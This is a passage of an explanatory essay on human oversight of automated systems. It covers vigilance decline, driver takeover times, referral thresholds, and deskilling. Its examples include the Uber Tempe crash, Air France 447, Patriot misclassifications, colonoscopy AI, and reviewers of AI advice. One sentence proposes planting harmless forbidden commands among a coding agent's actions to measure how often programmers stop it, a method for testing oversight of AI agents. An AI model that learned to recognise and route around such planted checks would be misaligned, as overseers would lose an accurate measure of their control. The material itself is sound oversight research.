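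Uber could have discovered the problem earlier, because the camera inside the car was recording. Supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In the eleven months to February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had examined this operator's videos before the crash.

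The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and wrote of monitoring automation that "humans are very poor at this task". The first claim goes slightly beyond the laboratory evidence. Participants in the cockpit experiments neglected the gauges because they had two other assigned tasks, while she chose to watch a programme, as the NTSB acknowledges. The vigilance decrement does not explain much either, since she was already looking down for long periods early in the trip. The case supports the view that a company relying on a person as the last protection has to design in a way to check that the person is watching, particularly when thousands of uneventful trips have given them little reason to.

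### Breaks, cameras and planted faults

Telling people to pay attention doesn't seem to work. Mackworth found that urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect on the decline, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate it. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses.

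These periods are far shorter than those in Uber's rules. Before the crash, Uber recommended a break after two and a half hours of driving and required one after four and a half. It later required a break after two hours and limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. Driving is more varied than a clock test, so the laboratory figures may not apply exactly. But if most of the decline happens in the first half hour, a break after two hours comes late. Two operators in the same car could swap roles much more often.

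Designers can also make faults easier to notice. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals better when they are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds) or can be both seen and heard. A green "OK" light that stays on during a fault, as in the cockpit experiments, makes the fault harder to notice.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB considered these changes a beginning. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, it had recommended that six manufacturers of driver-assistance systems develop better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. Checks on where someone is looking would have caught the operator in Tempe. They work less well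 against daydreaming, because a person can look at the road and think about something else.

Another remedy is to plant faults. In airport security, software can insert pictures of guns and knives into the X-ray images of real bags and then show the screener a message that the threat was not real. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback.

The earlier model can be used to estimate the benefit. Suppose an organisation adds 19 planted faults to every 1,000 cases, which contain one real fault on average, so that faults make up about 2 per cent of what the operator sees. An operator with a d′ of 2.93 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible should then relax the criterion, and would find about 550 of every 1,000 real faults instead of 185. False alarms would rise from 66 to about 2,550 per million real cases. These figures are calculated, not measured, though the disk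 experiment found changes in the same directions. The benefit may also continue after the planting stops, since people who first practised with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare.

The calculation assumes that the planted faults resemble the real ones. If every planted threat is a large pistol, screeners will learn to look for large pistols. Operators also spend time dealing with planted faults, and the organisation must make sure that none can do harm. An airline would have to use a simulator to keep its pilots alert, because it could not disable an engine in flight.

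Planting faults also lets an organisation measure how well people monitor. In normal operation, nobody knows what share of faults the operator catches, because a missed fault leaves no trace until it causes damage. If an organisation plants 200 faults and the operator reports 150, it can estimate that the operator catches 75 per cent of faults of that kind. A company whose programmers supervise coding agents could do the same in a test environment by occasionally inserting a forbidden but harmless command among the agent's actions and counting how often a programmer stops it.

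## Taking over from the automation

Operators have to act when they notice a fault or when the system requests help. In a successful handover, the system detects that it has reached its limit and alerts the operator, who works out what is happening and then acts. Each stage takes time, and a delay at one leaves less time for those that follow.

### Eight seconds on a motorway

In conditional automation, or level 3, the driver may do other things but must be ready to take over on request, whereas at level 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout. Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself at 30 metres a second, about 67 miles an hour, while the driver answers an email, and roadworks have closed the lane 240 metres ahead.

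| Time | What happens | Distance to the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The barrier comes within range of the sensors | 240 m |
| 1 s | The software finds no safe path and sounds a chime | 210 m |
| 2 s | The driver looks up | 180 m |
| 3.5 s | The driver has both hands on the wheel | 135 m |
| 5.5 s | The driver has understood that the lane is closed and checked the mirror | 75 m |
| 7.5 s | The car is in the next lane | 15 m |

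With these invented times, if the software had needed one more second to recognise the problem, the driver would have reached the barrier before finishing the lane change. The driver also holds the wheel for two seconds before knowing where to steer. An experiment that measures the response only until the driver's hands reach the wheel leaves out those two seconds.

Real alerts sometimes come too late or not at all. Uber's car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, which left no time for the later stages. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an airliner that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The crew relied on an automatic warning for this mistake, but the warning failed, and the plane crashed, killing all but one person on board.

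### When to refer a case

Decision software usually detects its limit by comparing its confidence with a threshold. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold, most fully in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing and referring a case to a person costs c. If the model's confidence p is the probability that its answer is right, an automatic decision has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referral is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the system should refer a case when:

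p < 1 − c

The value of c has to include the person's mistakes as well as their time. Reviewers at the claims office leave 50 errors in 500 referred claims, or 0.10 per claim. If their time on each claim counts as 0.02 of an error, c is 0.12, and the office should refer claims on which the model's confidence is below 88 per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, an automatic decision produces 0.20 expected errors, so the office should refer the claim. At 95 per cent, it produces only 0.05, so the system should decide the claim.

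Deciding the day's 500 referred claims automatically would produce 80 errors. Reviewing them produces 50 errors and takes staff time equivalent, by the same valuation, to another 10, so review leaves the office better off by the equivalent of 20 errors.

Chow's rule is optimal under its assumptions, but c, the penalty for referring a case, is rarely the same for every case. If a claim includes an illegible payslip, the reviewer may be no more able than the model to decide it correctly. Referring the claim then takes the reviewer's time without improving the decision, even though the model's confidence is very low.

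### Mistakes that raise no exception

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. All 120 errors among the claims office's automatic decisions were of this kind, because the model's confidence in each decision was high enough to avoid referral.

Using the rule at all means accepting some of these silent errors. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets 95 per cent of claims right when it reports 95 per cent confidence. Even a calibrated model with an average confidence of 98.7 per cent would make about 120 mistakes in 9,500 claims. Reviewing all 9,500 to find them would cost far more than it saved.

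Poor calibration is more dangerous because it makes the rule produce the wrong decision. Suppose the agency issues a new form on which claimants enter weekly pay in the box previously used for monthly pay. The model treats 400 a week as 400 a month, places the claimant well below the income limit and approves the claim with 99 per cent confidence. If 30 of every 100 such approvals are wrong, the true expected loss from an automatic decision is 0.30, well above the 0.12 for referral. But the rule calculates a loss of 0.01 from the reported confidence, so it refers none of these claims. Raising the threshold from 88 to 98 per cent would send reviewers many more claims, but these would still be approved automatically.

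People can instead decide in advance which kinds of case to trust the model with. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), using software that detects abusive online comments. They asked 240 crowdworkers to search a collection of comments by keyword and choose keywords for which they thought the model was reliable. In most conditions, the crowdworkers could see the model's predictions. The system would then report a comment only if it contained one of the chosen keywords and the model classified it as abusive.

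When the model had learned from the same community's comments, using keywords to limit where it applied was more precise than using the model or the keywords alone, meaning that a larger share of the reported comments were abusive. When the model had learned from different data, adding keywords also made it more precise, but the keywords worked better without the model. People could therefore improve a decent model by limiting where it applied, but they could not make a poor one worth using.

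The claims agency could apply the same idea by sending every new form to a reviewer until staff had checked a few hundred. That would expose the misread box however confident the model was. But it only works for changes somebody knows about, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of its automatic decisions.

### Out of the loop

An operator who takes over from automation has to find out what the process has been doing for the past few minutes, usually while something is going wrong, whereas someone who had been running it by hand would already know. The resulting slower and poorer performance is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator responding to an alarm has no chance to do.

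Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the growing pull to one side, but the autopilot corrected for it, so the pilots did not realise how serious the problem was until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

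The operator lacks what psychologists call situation awareness. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army report on air defence, gives Endsley's three-part definition: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A driver may see brake lights without realising that the whole lane is stopping, or realise this without judging how soon the car will reach the queue.

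Endsley and Kiris tested whether automation reduces this awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some decided without help, some received recommendations from an expert system, and others watched the system make the decisions, with or without the power to veto them. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

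People who had been using full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had been working by hand. Their answers to questions about the situation suggested that this was because they understood the information less well, though they had perceived it about as well as the others. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively observing one.

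An operator can look at every display and still lack the understanding that comes from making the decisions. This is a different problem from the neglected gauges in the cockpit experiments. A programmer who takes over from a coding agent after it has worked alone for 45 minutes has a similar difficulty, but usually has time to read the code first.

### How long drivers take

The most extensive measurements of takeover come from automated driving. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels about 80 metres. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

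Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing something else that required them to look away from the road. Because urgency affects speed, a slow response doesn't always indicate poor performance. In Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took back control of a simulated car when there was no emergency, taking from about 2 to 26 seconds. Many were presumably using the time to prepare.

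An average of 2.7 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. A warning timed for the average driver comes too late for slower ones, and a manufacturer has to plan for a driver who has put a laptop on the seat or dozed off. Most of these studies also took place in simulators, where participants knew they were in an experiment and expected something to happen. A driver who has made the same commute many times without incident may well be slower.

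### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended, because it could not fly safely without reliable airspeed readings. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

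The system had detected its limit and alerted the crew, so the first two stages of the handover had worked. The crew then only needed to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust, which keeps an aircraft in level cruise close to its speed. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, although the speed readings had been wrong for only about the first minute.

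A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The warning then became misleading because its software rejected the measurements when the recorded speed was very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilots correctly lowered the nose for a brief time, the measurements became valid and the warning started again.

The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It also discussed the effects of surprise and confusing displays. Automation is therefore only part of the explanation, but the case shows why an alert is not enough. The pilots were awake and in their seats and knew at once that they had control, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

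### The Patriot missiles of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies radar tracks as aircraft or as particular kinds of missile. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, they destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed its crew of two. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In April, they shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Hawley and colleagues attribute the shootings to such misclassification.

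The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its Tornado inquiry in 2004. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic request for friendly identification and received no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the crew had been trained mainly to recognise general threats, not to spot false alarms.

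This was a silent error with a person in the loop. The software did not mark the track as uncertain, so the crew had no exception to resolve and could only accept or doubt the classification. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, added in 2005 that operators had been trained to trust the software. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missile attacks at about 4,000 to one. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur eventually.

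Going back to manual control would not have been a simple remedy. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode monitored by operators, and they argue that the speed of modern threats makes automation necessary. They worry that supervising such a system is a different job from operating it, and that the Army did not understand well how to train people for it. They group the supervisor's problems into loss of situation awareness and decay of skill.

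### Skills that need practice

Automation deprives operators of practice. The night operator at the milk plant, for example, seldom ran the dryer by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that such operators need to be more skilled than average when they take over, because the process is probably behaving abnormally. She also warned that early automated plants benefited from supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack that experience.

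*The oversight paradox* (2026), published by the World Economic Forum, applies the argument to office work. It raises the question of when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, instead of writing them, loses skill at spotting what a contract has left out. It concludes that more capable AI can weaken human oversight. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements of lawyers, and reviewing a contract exercises some of the same skills as writing one.

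Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings a month than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. The two groups may differ in other ways, but lack of practice is the obvious explanation.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Practising only manual steering would therefore miss much of what pilots forget.

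### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

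*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations on the days without AI with examinations in the three months before it was introduced. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

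| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on the AI was partly responsible.

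The study compared two periods and did not assign endoscopists at random to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. In particular, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been hurrying, or the waiting-list patients may have been different in ways that the adjustments missed. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test whether they were hurrying.

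The results with AI add to the doubt. The rate with AI was higher than the rate without it, at 25.3 per cent against 22.4, but lower than the 28.4 per cent before AI arrived. The latter difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had been using it on other days and had got worse without it. Alternatively, busier clinics or different patients may have lowered the rate on all days.

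The fall was also largest in the centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 per examination to 0.063.

Some critics accepted the fall but disputed what it meant. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who get reliable help with one part of a task may shift their attention to other parts, such as checking that the camera has seen the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything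 else, so skill reallocation remains a hypothesis.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was on. They infer that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

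### What happened when the AI was removed

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested for deskilling in a different way. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-authored both the Polish study and the Norwegian trial.

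The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths.)

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence of lasting skill loss or improvement.

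The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a final rate of roughly 23 to 31 per cent. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas.

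Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced it. Those who already had high rates continued to improve. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

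The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not forgotten how to find adenomas. That would reassure a hospital that plans to abandon its software, but doctors whose software fails during a morning's work would have to take over at once, while they were still used to its help.

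### Earlier warnings and more active operators

More warning improves takeovers, up to a point. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted faster but generally less well. However, sensors detect distant objects less clearly, so a car that warns earlier will probably also give unnecessary warnings.

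Another approach is to automate only part of the task, so that the operator stays in the loop. Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation with thirty students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before they reached the centre. The levels differed in whether the student, the computer or both monitored the screen, generated strategies, selected one and carried it out. In some trials, the student had to take back full control at three random times, for a minute each time.

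*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that, in normal operation, students did best when they devised the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. But when the automation failed, students who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well. Students also performed worse when they and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

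Partial automation therefore doesn't always solve the problem. A designer who tests only normal operation may choose the arrangement that works worst when the automation fails. The result also depends on which part of the task the person keeps. Keeping people involved in decisions may preserve their understanding but not their manual skill.

### Practising without the automation

A system can also hand the whole task back to the operator for a while when nothing is wrong. Engineers call this adaptive automation, and *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes schedules for it. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested one such schedule in a simulated cockpit like the one in the complacency experiments. After 40 minutes with the automation on, some groups monitored the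 gauges themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than before.

Ten minutes of manual work can therefore restore attention within a session. It is harder to test whether regular practice preserves a professional's skills for years, and there is less evidence. The finding that long-haul pilots fly less precisely suggests that practice helps, but it doesn't show how much is enough.

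Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" periods, either in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. The World Economic Forum article recommends that institutions require practice without the system instead of leaving it to individuals. Neither source reports a trial of its proposal. In the Polish study, working without AI on some days did not prevent the fall, if AI caused it. But those days were meant for comparison, not as training with feedback on what the doctors had missed.

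Recording the two rates separately is sensible, but a hospital would need about 820 unassisted examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The Polish study had fewer than that from 19 doctors. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas would be more efficient. A doctor could review 50 recordings without AI in a few sessions, find out immediately which adenomas they had missed, and repeat the test with new recordings six months later.

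## Reviewing recommended decisions in experiments

A reviewer can replace right recommendations with wrong ones as well as correct mistakes, and when the model is good, there are far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. Reviewing still looks easier than taking over a moving car, since the system has already done the work and there is usually time to check it.

### When review raises accuracy

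Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, so that overturning a wrong output always gives the right answer. Let p be the model's accuracy, h the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f the share of right outputs that they wrongly overturn. Per case, reviewers remove h(1 − p) errors and add fp. Review therefore raises accuracy only if:

h / f > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each incorrect one. It is 5.25 for a model that is correct 84 per cent of the time, and 49 for one that is correct 98 per cent of the time.

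Reviewers at the claims office corrected 60 of 80 errors, so h is 75 per cent. They wrongly overturned 30 of 420 right decisions, so f is 1 in 14. The ratio of h to f is 10.5, twice the 5.25 they need on the referred claims. If the agency stopped deciding any claims automatically and had the same reviewers check all 10,000, they would correct 150 of the 200 errors but overturn 700 of the 9,800 right decisions, and errors would rise from 200 to 750.

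The table shows what these reviewers would do to 10,000 claims from models of different quality.

| Model accuracy | Ratio h/f needed | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 5.25 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 893 |
| 95% | 19 | 500 | 804 |
| 98% | 49 | 200 | 750 |
| 99.5% | 199 | 50 | 723 |

Raising the model's accuracy from 84 to 99.5 per cent removes almost all of its own errors but little more than a quarter of the errors in the final decisions, because the reviewers introduce nearly all of those that remain. These reviewers break even, correcting as many errors as they introduce, when the model is 91.3 per cent accurate.

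The calculation assumes that the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f stay the same, but they may not. Reviewers who knew that only one claim in 50 was wrong would probably adopt a stricter criterion. With the same ability to tell right from wrong (a d′ of 2.1) and the best possible criterion, they would correct about 45 of the 200 errors and introduce about 19, leaving 174. This is a small improvement for reading 10,000 claims, and it requires them to let more than three-quarters of the original errors through.

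It also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the agency reviews only refusals, 98 per cent of which are correct, and considers a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. The ratio needed then falls from 49 to 4.9, so the same reviewers are worth having even though they increase the number of errors.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

The values of h and f in the claims example are invented, but several experiments have measured how real reviewers respond to wrong recommendations. In one of the largest, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check the grade on a piece of student work in their own subject.

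Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the given grade was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the given grade was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an algorithm had. The researchers had chosen the grade themselves, so only its stated source differed. The teachers then entered their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one, which would be 3 points for a teacher who copied the 5.

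When the grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent of the average distance when teachers thought a colleague had given the grade. When the grade was too lenient, the average distances were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an algorithm, and the difference was not significant.

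The size of the gaps under both labels seems more worrying than the 22 per cent, which has had most of the attention. Anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers, yet nearly half of a three-point error remained even when it came from a colleague. Teachers were also further from the fair grade in the lenient version than in the harsh one, whichever label they saw. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* accurately reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates regardless of the source, but this could wrongly suggest that they corrected them well.

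The label mattered only for harsh grades, and the researchers think this is because strictness made the algorithm look competent. In their analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73 per cent of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47 per cent, which add up to more than 100 per cent because the two overlap. This explanation fits awkwardly with the other data, because teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human grader even in the harsh version, though by a smaller margin. They also gave these ratings after entering the grade, so they may have been justifying it.

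In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said of the teachers that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This is a reason not to measure oversight with a questionnaire. The label effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

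Each teacher graded one exercise, for a 50-cent donation to charity, and had little reason to be careful. A teacher with thirty real scripts has more at stake but also less time and no checklist. The experiment therefore shows that an AI label can make an obvious error more likely to go uncorrected, but it does not estimate how many errors go uncorrected in schools.

### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

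The teachers' experiment varied the label and kept the recommendation the same. A well-known earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), varied the recommendation. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was correct, radiologists of every experience level were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for the inexperienced, 25 per cent for the moderately experienced and 46 per cent for the very experienced. Experience therefore made almost no difference unless the suggestion was wrong.

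More recent work has used language models. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent of participants consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

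Wrong advice still influenced physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training, but because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. The teachers' study has led to another training programme, which Monash Business School says will show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Nobody has yet reported whether the programme works.

### Recruiters and lenders who disregarded advice

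People also reject advice they would do better to follow. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found this when they tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Their experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking.

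The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return some of the money they had been lent. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums, or on how much that applicant had paid back.

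About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest received grades from a "generic" system, which used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told those who had a system which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

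Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the system, whichever system they had. The professionals earned no more than the people without any AI.

The professionals gave the discriminatory system as much weight as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not remove bias by nationality.

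Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The 55 per cent figure supports this conclusion. But rejecting a lot of advice does little to prevent discrimination if people reject good and bad advice alike. A biased system can still shift the overall outcome through the minority of choices it influences.

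Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest reasons for their scepticism. They doubted that an AI system could rate an interview and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidance on when to override and continuous monitoring of outcomes. Monitoring seems more important, since the bias in this experiment is visible only across many choices between applicants.

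### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at how experts combine a prediction with their own opinion. They paid 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients' chest X-rays under four experimental conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the addition of an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They judged the answers against the combined opinion of five senior chest specialists. That opinion could be wrong, but most of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

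The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them to the radiologists did not improve their performance on average. Clinical history did help, so the radiologists were able to use extra information. Their answers also moved towards the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. Seeing the predictions improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

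Additional information should never hurt a person who uses it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same image.

To see the effect of the second mistake, suppose that a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray leads the radiologist to raise the probability to 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. The AI also gives 70 per cent, because of the same shadow. If the AI has used no other evidence, the right answer is still 70 per cent. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion multiplies the odds, gets 49 to 9, and concludes that the probability is 84 per cent. Giving the AI's evidence half weight yields 78 per cent, which is still too high.

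Underweighting on its own does less harm than double counting. In the researchers' theoretical model, a person who only underweighted the AI's predictions would always do better with the AI than without it, though not as well as possible. Double counting can make the AI's help harmful. Training that urges radiologists to trust the AI more would address underweighting but make double counting worse.

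### Tutors who overrode correct answers

The mammography study suggests that experience protects reviewers from bad advice. Experience can also lead them to reject good advice, as *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants read what tutors had said to students after a maths problem and judged whether it was effective praise, such as acknowledging the student's effort instead of just saying "good job".

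Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with it. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers selected cases so that 80 per cent of them were right. In one condition, participants saw only the AI's answer. In the others, they also saw a written explanation, highlighted phrases or both.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
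| Accuracy with the AI's answer | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong AI answers corrected (h) | 34.0% | 24.5% |
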